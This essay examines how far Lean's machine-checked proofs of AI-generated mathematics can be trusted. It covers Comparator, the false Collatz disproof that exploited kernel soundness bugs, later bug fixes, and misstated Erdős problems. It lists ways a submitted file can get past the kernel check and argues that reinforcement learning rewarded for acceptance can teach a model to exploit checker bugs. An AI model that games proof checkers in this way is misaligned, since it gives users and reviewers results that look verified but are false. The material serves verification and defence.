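The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built Comparator for a series of competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes how it works. The auditor supplies a list of permitted axioms and a challenge file containing the statement she wants proved. The finder supplies a solution file. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop a program from altering the rest of the computer, and exports the results as plain data. All later steps happen outside the sandbox and don't run the finder's code.

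Comparator first confirms that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge. It compares both the statement and every definition the statement depends on, because a solution could keep the same wording but change what it means. For example, a solution to the challenge of proving 0 + n = n could redefine addition so that the answer is always the second number, which would make the theorem true by definition. Comparator then checks the solution's axioms against the permitted list and replays the entire solution through the kernel.

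The replay is needed because compiling a file does not guarantee that the kernel has checked everything in it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), who use Comparator to mark a test for AI systems, list several ways to bypass the kernel check in *FrontierMath Erdős*. For example, one of Lean's options turns the check off, and a program inside the file can insert a theorem directly into Lean's records. An unchecked lemma could be false, and a single false lemma is enough to prove anything. Comparator therefore ignores the result of the first compilation and checks every lemma from the beginning.

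The auditor also should not compile the solution herself before running Comparator, because code in the solution could rewrite her challenge file. Comparator would then compare the proof with the wrong statement.

Some challenges leave a definition blank for the finder to fill in, and a person or another program has to look at what the finder put there. Reservoir's example is a challenge to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The finder has to supply an answer and prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when the answer does. The auditor expects "true" or "false", but a finder could give the Riemann hypothesis itself as the answer, and the proof would then be trivial and pass every check.

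OpenAI wrote both the challenge files and the solutions for the ten results. Running Comparator on them shows that the solutions prove the statements in OpenAI's challenges, but a reader still has to read those statements. According to noze, one file lists the twelve main theorems with their names, their locations and the axioms they use, so the reader has twelve statements to read rather than 249 pages.

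### What remains trusted after a pass

A reader whose run of Comparator succeeds still relies on Lean's logic, including its three axioms. An inconsistency in these would affect every Lean proof that used them, not just OpenAI's.

She also relies on the kernel, which is a more practical worry, as the false Collatz disproof showed. In *What is the kernel?*, ammkrn writes that amateurs can build a separate checker for Lean, though not in an afternoon, and several now exist. Comparator can run one called nanoda, written in Rust, alongside Lean's own kernel, so that a false proof has to get past both. The reader must turn this option on, since it is off in the sample settings. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented another checker that can recheck all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. That is fast enough that there is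 little reason to rely on one kernel for a major result.

Comparator and its sandbox could also have bugs, and the sandbox depends on the operating system and hardware. Reservoir lists a known weakness in the current sandbox and gives a command that guards against it. These risks matter most to someone running hostile code, and readers can reduce them by repeating the check on separate machines.

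Finally, we have to trust a human reading of the statement. Reading 0 + n = n takes a moment. For the non-sofic group, the reader has to know what soficity means, find its definition in the Lean file and check that the two agree. The repository labels OpenAI's files "agent-reviewed", which presumably means that AI agents had reviewed them and mathematicians had not. Given the misstated problems in Google DeepMind's Erdős searches, I would have more confidence in the ten titles if specialists had approved the twelve statements.

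### Why checking costs less than finding

Someone looking for a proof has to choose what to do at each step, while a checker only has to confirm that each choice was legitimate. If a proof has twenty steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, a blind search could face 10^20 sequences of moves, but a checker reads only twenty steps. Good mathematicians and good programs prune most of those sequences early, but they still have to find the useful idea, which the checker is given. In the proof that 0 + n = n, the author had to think of using induction and pick a property to prove by it, and the term contains both choices.

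A person checking a finished proof does not have to repeat any of the work of looking for it, and the history of the ten problems shows how much work that can be. The Next Web reports that the new bound on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space is the first general improvement since 1978. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years of graduate school on another of the problems, and says he didn't make much progress when he tried GPT-5.5 on it a month before the announcement.

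After an argument is found, somebody has to write it out formally before Lean can check it. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model may find a correct argument and still fail at this stage, often because the argument relies on standard results that nobody has yet added to Mathlib. OpenAI and its model did this work for the ten results. A sceptic has to download the files, run the check on a computer and read twelve statements, but she doesn't need to believe anything OpenAI says about how the search went.

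Checking can still take a long time, as it did for the inequalities in Flyspeck, and a successful check does not explain the proof.

### What mathematicians have said about the results

Yuen's reaction illustrates this last point. He had worked on games for two cooperating players who cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles. The problem is how fast their chance of winning every copy of a game falls as they play more copies at once, if they cannot be sure of winning a single copy. Yuen proved in 2016 that this chance falls at least at a polynomial rate, and OpenAI's result is that it falls exponentially. He presumed the proof was correct, partly because of the Lean version, and was pleased that it started from his own paper. But he wrote that he didn't yet understand it. He thought he might check the calculations in an afternoon and still not know why anyone would have tried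 this approach. He also complained that the manuscript explained routine matters at length and introduced the crucial step without comment.

Other specialists objected to how OpenAI had presented the results. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University accuses the company of effectively plagiarising his research. The proof about packing balls depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, but the manuscript presented that argument as new. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the non-sofic group until he and his colleagues traced the key step in its construction to ideas in two papers, from 2016 and 2019. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians tried to give proper credit, and he blames the company's publicity. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the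 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

OpenAI announced that no one had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that the company later changed this wording and that a spokesperson promised small updates to the manuscript.

These objections affect what the results show about Astra, not whether the proofs are valid. If much of a solution was already in the literature, the model had less to discover, and the problem's age makes the remaining part seem harder than it was.

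Experts also say that some of the problems were hard. Thomas Bloom, who runs erdosproblems.com, has criticised the use of his list to measure progress in AI because many of its problems are obscure and easy. Yet Adamczewski and Bloom describe two of the problems that OpenAI resolved, numbers 146 and 183, as famous in their field and the subject of numerous papers. They call these solutions and an earlier one by an OpenAI model "a watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research.

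It is less clear how far Astra was ahead of other models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who gave the ten problems to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Alpöge reported five solutions within a day, with a generic prompt and no internet access. The critic Gary Marcus took this as proof that OpenAI should have run a control group, and thezvi agrees that trying an older model with a similar budget would have been more responsible.

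Alpöge's experiment suggests that Astra was not the only model capable of such work. But the experiment's five out of ten should not be compared with Astra's ten out of ten, because OpenAI chose the list from problems that Astra had already solved. Alpöge also knew before he started that an AI system could solve each problem, which OpenAI could not have known when it chose what to try.

### The $2,000 and the missing number

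OpenAI's page puts the cost of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000, so the figure covers all ten results and the average is about $200. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and OpenAI priced them at the rate it charges for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American also gives $2,000 as the total, but Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each result.

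The figure covers finding the solutions. On the most natural reading, it leaves out the later work on the manuscripts and the Lean files, and noze points out that it excludes the cost of training the model and of the people involved. It also appears to leave out problems that Astra failed to solve. Willison remarked on the day of the release that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them.

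OpenAI calls the ten results "a selection", and thezvi quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, as saying that it "did try other major problems without success", though without spending much on any of them. Brown did not say how many other problems it tried, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate Astra's success rate from this release.

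## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026

On 25 July 2026, a week before OpenAI released its ten results, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with the help of AI, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The file contained no "sorry", and both Lean and the independent checker nanoda accepted it. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

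The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that repeating a simple procedure eventually takes every positive whole number to 1. The procedure halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, the sequence climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. A counterexample would be a number whose sequence grows without limit or gets stuck in a loop that does not include 1. Computers have tried an enormous range of starting numbers without finding one, so a disproof would have been very surprising.

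### From publication to repair

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from an account of the episode by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. On 28 July, three days after Kumar published his file, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", which should have no proof in Lean, and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

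Lean's kernel did not check one part of certain complicated definitions, so it could accept a badly formed expression there. The nanoda checker did check that part, but older versions of it did not check a name in another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it had been fixed about a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar's file therefore passed an out-of-date version of nanoda, but the current version would have rejected it.

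The two bugs were unrelated, so it was odd that they were discovered so close together. Kumar believed this was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had recently become good enough to find the bug in Lean. On either account, the file suggests that the model had some skill at finding faults in checkers, but it is not evidence that the model was good at number theory.

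Kumar doesn't seem to have expected the file to fool experts for long. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong signed by Max and Thomas, Max says that anyone who reviewed the file, including Anthropic's model Claude, could tell that it was cheating. Max also says that Kumar published the disproof as part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote. Kumar thus had a commercial interest in showing that an unverified checker can fail, but Gopinathan's short file proved that the bug was real.

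### Why a proof of one contradiction proves everything

A file that starts from a contradiction can "disprove" the Collatz conjecture without any mathematics about the Collatz procedure. Suppose someone has proved both that 7 is even and that 7 is not even. By the first proof, either 7 is even or the Collatz conjecture is false, because an "either-or" statement is true whenever one half is true. By the second proof, 7 is not even, so the Collatz conjecture must be false. The same steps would prove that the conjecture is true, or that 2 = 5.

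Lean gets from False to any other statement even more directly. One way to use an assumption in Lean is to go through every form that a proof of it could take and derive the conclusion in each case. There is no way to build a proof of False, so there are no cases and the conclusion follows at once. This rule is harmless as long as nobody can prove False. Once the kernel accepts a proof of False, a cheat can get any statement accepted, as the Lean Language Reference warned in *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), its notes for the 28 July release.

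A soundness bug does not invalidate proofs that make no use of it. To trigger this one, someone had to write a program that passed a definition directly to the kernel. The part of Lean that normally reads what people type would have rejected the same definition, so a mathematician was very unlikely to trigger the bug by honest mistake. The existing theorems in Mathlib were no less valid on 28 July than the day before, although it was sensible to check them again.

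### A fault in the program

De Moura described the problem as an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. Lean's rules require every expression to have the right type. Kumar's file broke that requirement and the kernel did not detect it, much as Kempe's readers overlooked the case missing from his proof of the four colour theorem. The developers fixed the kernel by adding the missing check, without changing Lean's axioms or logical rules. If the rules themselves had allowed the contradiction, even a perfect checker would have accepted it. The developers would then have had to change the logic, and mathematicians might have lost theorems that depended on the old rules.

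In other cases, people may be unable to tell whether a strange proof exposes an error in the program or in the rules. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs at the Mathlib Initiative, would therefore like Lean's logic to have a complete mathematical description, rather than being implicitly defined as "whatever the kernel accepts". He is particularly worried about inductive types, such as the natural numbers, which Lean builds up from basic pieces. The Collatz bug was in the code for inductive types, but it was clearly an error in the program, because nobody disputes the rule that an expression needs the right type.

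### Other soundness bugs in 2026

Carneiro notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. Other proof assistants have had such bugs. Paulson, who first developed Isabelle, admits in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found them in Isabelle too, and says he wasn't writing about the Collatz affair to gloat.

In 2026 people began using AI models to look for these bugs. Early in the year, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant Gonthier used for the four colour theorem. The same search found no proof of a contradiction in Lean's official kernel. That looked reassuring at the time, though the search might have missed bugs that a better searcher could find.

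On 22 July, three days before Kumar published his file, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a malicious program could exploit the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. Comparator passes only plain data to the kernel, so this bug did not threaten its users. The Collatz bug was more serious because the faulty definition survived as plain data and could get past Comparator.

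Lean's next full release came out on 10 August. Its notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. One of the other three could also get past Comparator unless the user had turned on a separate checker such as nanoda.

The September release fixed three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), one arose because the result of a kernel check could depend on which checks the kernel had run earlier. In another, the kernel processed a kind of expression that it should have rejected. The third was in the software that runs the kernel, where a counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The developers also stopped Lean from using old versions of an outside arithmetic library,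 because errors in that library could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

That makes eight soundness bugs fixed in less than eight weeks. Each fix makes Lean's kernel more reliable, but finding so many so quickly suggests that there are others. It also makes Lean 3's clean record less impressive, since nobody searched that kernel with tools like these.

Some bugs can produce a false proof even when the kernel works correctly. In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which "proved" the theorem in a few lines, with the usual blue ticks beside the result. It exploited a Lean function for extracting part of a text, which gave different answers when evaluated from its definition and when run as compiled code. Because the proof used "native_decide" to run the compiled code, an auditor who listed its axioms would have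 seen an extra one. Listing the axioms would not reveal a bug in the kernel.

### How selection returns

If a checker sometimes makes mistakes, the reliability of an accepted proof depends on what else people submit. Let π be the share of submitted proofs that are valid, s the share of valid proofs that the checker accepts and f the share of invalid proofs that it accepts. Out of all submissions, a fraction πs are valid and accepted, and a fraction (1 − π)f are invalid and accepted. The chance that an accepted proof is valid is therefore

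P(valid | accepted) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

If f is zero and the checker accepts some valid proofs, the answer is 1 however small π is. If f is above zero, the answer depends on π, and π depends on which problems people choose and how well they can solve them.

Here are three illustrative cases with ten million submissions each. For simplicity, the checker accepts every valid proof, so s is 1. A real checker may run out of time or memory on some valid proofs.

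| Share valid (π) | False acceptance rate (f) | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Chance that an accepted proof is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^-6 | 1,000,000 | 9 | over 99.999% |
| 10^-5 | 10^-6 | 100 | about 10 | about 91% |
| 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 | about 10,000 | about 1% |

The top row could describe a system working on problems that it can often solve. In the middle row the checker is equally good, but the system attempts problems so hard that only one submission in 100,000 is valid, and nine per cent of the accepted proofs are false. Screening healthy people for a rare disease presents the same difficulty, since even a good test can produce many false alarms when hardly anyone is ill. In the bottom row invalid submissions also get past the checker more often, and nearly everything it accepts is wrong.

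π is probably zero for disproofs of the Collatz conjecture. If the conjecture is true and Lean's logic is consistent, no valid disproof exists, so any disproof a checker accepts is false. An expert who heard about Kumar's file was therefore right to suspect a bug before giving up the conjecture. When a check can fail, the argument no longer screens off authority completely, so a reader should still give some weight to how plausible the theorem was beforehand and to who or what produced the proof.

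The formula gives only a starting point, for a reader who knows nothing about the proof except that the file passed. She can learn more by looking for code that passes definitions directly to the kernel, running another checker or asking a specialist whether the main idea makes sense. Each of these helps a little more to tell valid proofs from invalid ones.

### Why rewards for acceptance can raise the error rate

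The value of f depends on what people submit as well as on the checker, because f is the share of invalid submissions that get through. For honest mistakes by mathematicians, f may be close to zero, because such mistakes rarely involve the odd expressions that trigger kernel bugs. But f was 1 for copies of Kumar's file submitted to Lean as it stood on 25 July.

An automated search can move from the first situation towards the second without anyone intending it. Suppose a program generates candidate proofs and stops as soon as the kernel accepts one. If the problem has no valid proof, the program will return either nothing or a false proof. A search that uses the checker's error messages to improve its next attempt may be more likely than a random search to find a false proof, since the messages can guide it towards an expression the checker handles badly.

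Training can make the effect stronger. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, which makes similar attempts more likely in future. Lean is attractive for this because it can check an enormous number of proofs without human help. Suppose a model practises on a thousand problems beyond its ability. Its honest attempts all fail, so if one attempt happens to trigger a kernel bug, only that attempt is rewarded, and the model becomes more likely to repeat it. After enough rounds, the model may use the bug on every problem it can't solve. f would then have risen from almost nothing to a large number, even though the kernel had not changed.

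Max and Thomas both expect some capable model to cheat in this way. They point out in their post that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all the bugs the company reported on purpose, or whether some turned up when a model exploited them during training. Lean's September release notes attribute those three bugs to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search. No published evidence shows that a model learned to exploit a Lean kernel bug by being rewarded for it, but developers create that incentive whenever they reward acceptance.

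### When two checkers are better than one

An invalid proof that has to pass two checkers is less likely to succeed. If each checker accepts one invalid proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same invalid proof about once in a million times. But the general rule for an invalid proof is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts | first accepts).

The two error rates multiply only if the checkers' mistakes are independent. If the checkers share all their bugs, the second accepts every false proof that the first accepts, so it adds no protection. If half of the first checker's false acceptances come from a shared bug, the combined rate is at least one in 2,000, which is 500 times the one-in-a-million rate that independence would give.

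Checkers often share bugs because one programmer has copied another's design. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types follows the official kernel's. The page *Checker "lean4lean"* on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares Lean checkers, says that Lean4Lean "likely shares some implementation bugs" with the official kernel and is not really independent.

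Separately written code doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in a different programming language from Lean's official kernel, and the two had unrelated bugs. Kumar's file still got past both checkers because it exploited both bugs. Ordinary mistaken proofs might almost never have triggered both, but someone who knows of a bug in each checker can choose a submission that does, and then the checkers' errors are not independent.

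The extra checker still made cheating harder, because the false disproof needed two distinct bugs. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date. The September bugs support his conclusion. Both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the bug about earlier questions failed against nanoda. Nanoda accepted the false proof from the next bug, but Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have that bug. The counter overflow cannot occur in nanoda or other checkers that don't run on Lean's own software. Although Lean4Lean missed the Collatz bug, a reader who used current versions of both checkers would probably have caught each of these false proofs.

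A second checker is likely to catch more false proofs if developers keep it out of training. A model rewarded only when both the official kernel and nanoda accept a proof may learn to produce false proofs that both accept. If developers use nanoda only for a final check, training has not rewarded the model for exploiting nanoda's particular bugs, so the two checkers' errors are more likely to be independent.

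### Verified checkers, updates and repeated checks

Programmers can also try to prove that the checker itself is correct. This is the long-term aim of Lean4Lean, and Carneiro reports that the work had exposed one soundness bug by 2024. But Thomas says that inductive types, particularly nested ones, are among the last parts of Lean4Lean still to be proved correct. The Collatz bug was in the handling of these types, which the proofs about Lean4Lean did not yet cover.

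Even a complete proof of this kind would show only that the program follows Lean's rules. Readers would still have to trust that those rules are consistent, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean cannot prove its own logic consistent unless that logic is inconsistent. Someone would also have to check the proof itself. Breitner has taken a more modest approach with lean-inductive-models, a tool that translates inductive types into simpler constructions and checks those. It caught both exploits of the September bug about earlier questions.

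When someone finds a bug, people can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. This is a great advantage over human refereeing, where a second reading takes about as much work as the first. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists 33.7 minutes for the official kernel to recheck all of Mathlib and 16 minutes for nanoda. OpenAI released its ten results four days after the Collatz fix but before the fixes of August and September. Anyone worried about those later bugs can recheck the files with a newer kernel.

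Exported data is the best format for storing the proof for this purpose. New releases of Lean change how some tactics behave, so an old source file may need repairs before it compiles. An exported file already contains the finished terms, so a new kernel can usually read them without running any tactics.

Updating a checker promptly matters because cheats can learn what to try from a bug report, and an AI model may have read it. But updates protect only against known bugs. Lean Kernel Arena has a test suite of 140 valid and 97 invalid proofs, which helps the writers of new checkers avoid known errors, but a checker with a perfect score may still have unknown ones. In a January discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Breitner described the arena as one piece of a larger puzzle, because it tests how programs judge an exported file but doesn't cover the ways that code could cheat before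 the export.

Rechecking also can't undo what a model has learned. If developers rewarded false proofs for a month before someone fixed the kernel, they can find those proofs by rechecking the stored files. But the model has already been trained on them, and it may keep looking for similar bugs.

### A wager on the next false proof

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts within a year of their post. Max wins if an AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator and gets attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers on Zulip, a chat forum for Lean users, and if they take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can come from a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong formal statement.

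Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and he thinks their tricks will soon be too subtle for a quick review. Thomas agrees that there are more bugs to find and that models will exploit them. He bets against Max because investigators can inspect a suspicious Lean proof in many ways, and he thinks a trick that gets past the kernel is unlikely to get past every other check. For example, investigators can open the exported data without running any of the prover's code, or write a definition back out as ordinary Lean source and see whether Lean still accepts it. The definition in Kumar's file fails the second test.

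Thomas's argument is persuasive for famous problems, since a disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts the people who know where to look. It is less reassuring for very long proofs, and Thomas himself worries about a small exploit inside a large package. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, far more than any group of experts could read. Thomas's argument also gives little reason to trust minor results. If a company publishes hundreds at once, few may attract two experienced Lean programmers for even an hour, and a false one could go unnoticed for much longer than 48 hours.

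## Correct proofs of the wrong statement in Google DeepMind's Erdős searches

Even a kernel with no bugs can accept a proof of the wrong statement, because a formal statement may differ from the problem a mathematician had in mind. Often the difference is a single missing condition, without which a problem that has been open for decades may be solvable in a few lines. People found many such differences when they began trying AI systems on the Erdős problems, many of which Erdős posed briefly, leaving out conditions he thought obvious.

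### Problem 124 and its easier version

Problem 124 concerns sums of powers of chosen whole numbers. Each number must be at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each chosen number d, must add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, with each power used at most once. For example, 20 is 4^2 + 3^1 + 7^0.

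In late 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version of the problem to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. Aristotle proved that the answer is yes, and Lean accepted the proof. But this version allows the power d^0, which is 1. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed the harder version in 1996. In that version, the sums can use only powers from some chosen exponent upwards, which rules out 1, and the chosen numbers must have no common factor. Erdős left out these conditions when he repeated the question in later papers.

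If 1 is available, a short argument is enough. For 3, 4 and 7, the powers in increasing order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Suppose the powers up to some point in such a list add up to S, and sums of them give every number up to S. If the next power x is at most S + 1, adding it extends the range to every number up to S + x. So it is enough to show that x is always at most S + 1. For each chosen number d, let d^m be its first power not yet used, which is at least x. The powers of d already used add up to (d^m − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, S is at least x − 1.

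Without the ones, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins with 3. No sum gives 1 or 2, so the argument cannot start.

Alexeev took his statement from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper describing the collection, the statement at first also contained an unintended extra condition. An extra condition can make a theorem easier to prove, since the prover may assume it, but Aristotle's proof did not use this one. The proof therefore still worked after people removed the condition, but it solved only the easier version of the problem.

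### Problem 728 and its vague wording

Problem 728 was worded so vaguely that mathematicians had to agree on what it meant before they could say whether anyone had solved it. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. For example, if a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the gap is 2, and 10! × 2! is 12 times 7! × 5!. The aim is to make the gap larger than a given multiple of log n while keeping a and b each at least a fixed fraction of n.

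Taken literally, the problem is trivial. Let a, b and n all be 100. Both products are then 100! × 100!, so one divides the other, and the gap is 100, while log n is only about 4.6. Larger values of n work in the same way, and the gap eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. *Formal Conjectures* classes this as a mathematical error in the source, which should also have set an upper limit to keep the gap close to log n.

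According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a formal proof on 4 January 2026. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an argument in ordinary language, and Aristotle had produced the Lean version. Contributors to the erdosproblems.com forum pointed out that the question was vague and that the proof answered one reading of it. They came to regard the proof as a partial result and identified the reading they thought Erdős had intended. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that reading, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a second formal proof.

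The second theorem is that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many examples have a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. In these examples, a and b are also below n by a fixed fraction, which rules out the trick with 100. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. The problem then becomes whether the binomial coefficient C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m). For a prime p, the number of times p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. The proof therefore requires an m that produces many carries for every prime up to 2k, while none of the k numbers after m is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. Counting the unsuitable values of m between M and 2M shows that, for large M, at least one suitable value remains.

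Lean accepted both the 4 January and 6 January proofs, so mathematicians had to read the statements to tell the partial result from the full one. Sothanaphan describes Problem 728 as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously, and a forum member who searched for an earlier solution found none. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the problem minor and says that known methods were enough to solve it. Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work used similar ideas, soon obtained much the same result by extending his own argument.

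### The search of 700 open problems

Google DeepMind met the same difficulty on a larger scale. In December 2025 it ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its model Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems that erdosproblems.com listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) describes the search. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so no kernel could check them. An AI verifier discarded most of the answers, and mathematicians examined the remaining 212.

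| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Candidate solutions after the AI verifier | 212 |
| Candidates too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Candidates with fundamentally flawed proofs | 137 |
| Correct proofs, but only under an unintended reading | 50 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |

More than two thirds of the 200 candidate proofs that the mathematicians could grade were wrong, even though they had already passed an AI verifier. Formal checking would be a good remedy for those errors. But 50 of the 63 correct proofs (79%) answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, and Lean would have accepted all 50 if someone had formalised them along with the unintended readings of the problems.

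Of the 13 remaining answers, eight were already in the literature and five seemed to be new. However, *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on a system for turning written proofs into Lean, says that Google DeepMind reported four autonomous solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, discusses the search as one that separated solutions already in the literature from other progress.

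The two counts may use different criteria, or someone may have found an earlier solution to one of the five. Such discoveries are common. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the example of problem 397, for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof. The problem turned out to have been a question in China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad. The safest claim is that the search of 700 problems produced four or five solutions that seemed new, a success rate of less than 1%.

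One of these solutions, to Problem 1051, now also has a formal proof. The problem asks whether the sum of the fractions 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) must be irrational when the whole numbers aₙ grow fast enough. *LeanMarathon* started from a paper containing Aletheia's solution and a separate file with the statements to prove. The separate file prevented the system from making its task easier by writing a weaker theorem.

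### The search of 353 Lean statements

In its second search, Google DeepMind worked in Lean from the start, using a system called AlphaProof Nexus (Tsoukalas and colleagues, *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search*, 2026). Adamczewski (2026) explains in *OEIS Open* that the full version of the system keeps a pool of proof sketches, Lean files that compile but still have gaps. Copies of Gemini pick sketches from the pool and revise them in response to Lean's error messages. They can also pass a single gap to AlphaProof, an older system that searches for a proof step by step. Other copies of Gemini rank the sketches so that the more promising ones are picked more often. The search stops when a sketch has no gaps and passes the final check.

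Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Because this figure accounts for the failures, it is much more informative than a list of successes. But the collection often divides one problem into several parts or includes variants of different strength, so the nine statements may come from fewer than nine problems.

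Adamczewski and Bloom later worked out that the nine statements belong to seven problems. AlphaProof Nexus unambiguously resolved four of these, numbers 26, 125, 152 and 846. For number 26, it disproved a weaker claim proposed by Gérald Tenenbaum, which also disproves the original because the original implies the weaker claim. It settled two of the three parts of number 12 and only a variant of number 138 that Erdős had also posed, so 12 and 138 both remain open.

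The seventh, number 741, is harder to classify because its first part depends on what "density" means. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the set's share of the numbers up to N approaches as N grows. For some sets, this share never settles. About 56% of the numbers up to 1,999 begin with the digit 1, but only about 11% of those up to 9,999 do, and the share keeps moving between these levels as N grows. This set therefore has an upper density of about 56% and a lower density of about 11%, but no exact density. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim in problem 741 for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open. The website marks the problem as solved. A reader could therefore credit the search with nine statements, seven problems at least partly settled, five problems marked as solved, or four solved without dispute.

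### Why misstated problems are over-represented among solved ones

Misstated problems are often easier than the real ones, so even a small share of them in a collection can account for most of a solver's results. Suppose 5% of a collection's 700 statements, or 35, are misstated, and a solver settles 60% of those and 1% of the rest. It solves 21 misstated problems and about seven correctly stated ones. Someone who knew only that 5% of the collection was misstated would have expected just one or two of these roughly 28 solutions to be for misstated problems.

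In general, let w be the share of statements that are misstated, u the share of those that the solver settles and v the share of faithful statements that it settles. The share of solutions that answer a misstated problem is

wu / (wu + (1 − w)v).

The same reasoning applied to a checker that sometimes accepts false proofs, although here every proof is valid. If the solver improves and settles 20% of the faithful statements, it solves 133 of them, and the misstated share of its solutions falls from 75% to 14%. Correcting statements also helps, but with the original solver and only 1% of the statements misstated, more than a third of the solutions would still answer the wrong problem. The risk is therefore greatest on problems that a system can hardly ever solve, where success would be most impressive.

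Aletheia's 79% is close to the 75% in this example only by coincidence. Aletheia worked from ordinary language and could interpret a vague question in more than one way. If one interpretation has an easy proof and another has none that Aletheia can find, only the easy one can lead to a candidate proof that passes grading.

Some misstatements make a problem harder or impossible, and these will be rare among the solutions. A missing condition may make a statement false for a trivial reason. A solver that has to prove the statement will then fail, but one that is also allowed to disprove it can find the counterexample and report that it has resolved an open problem.

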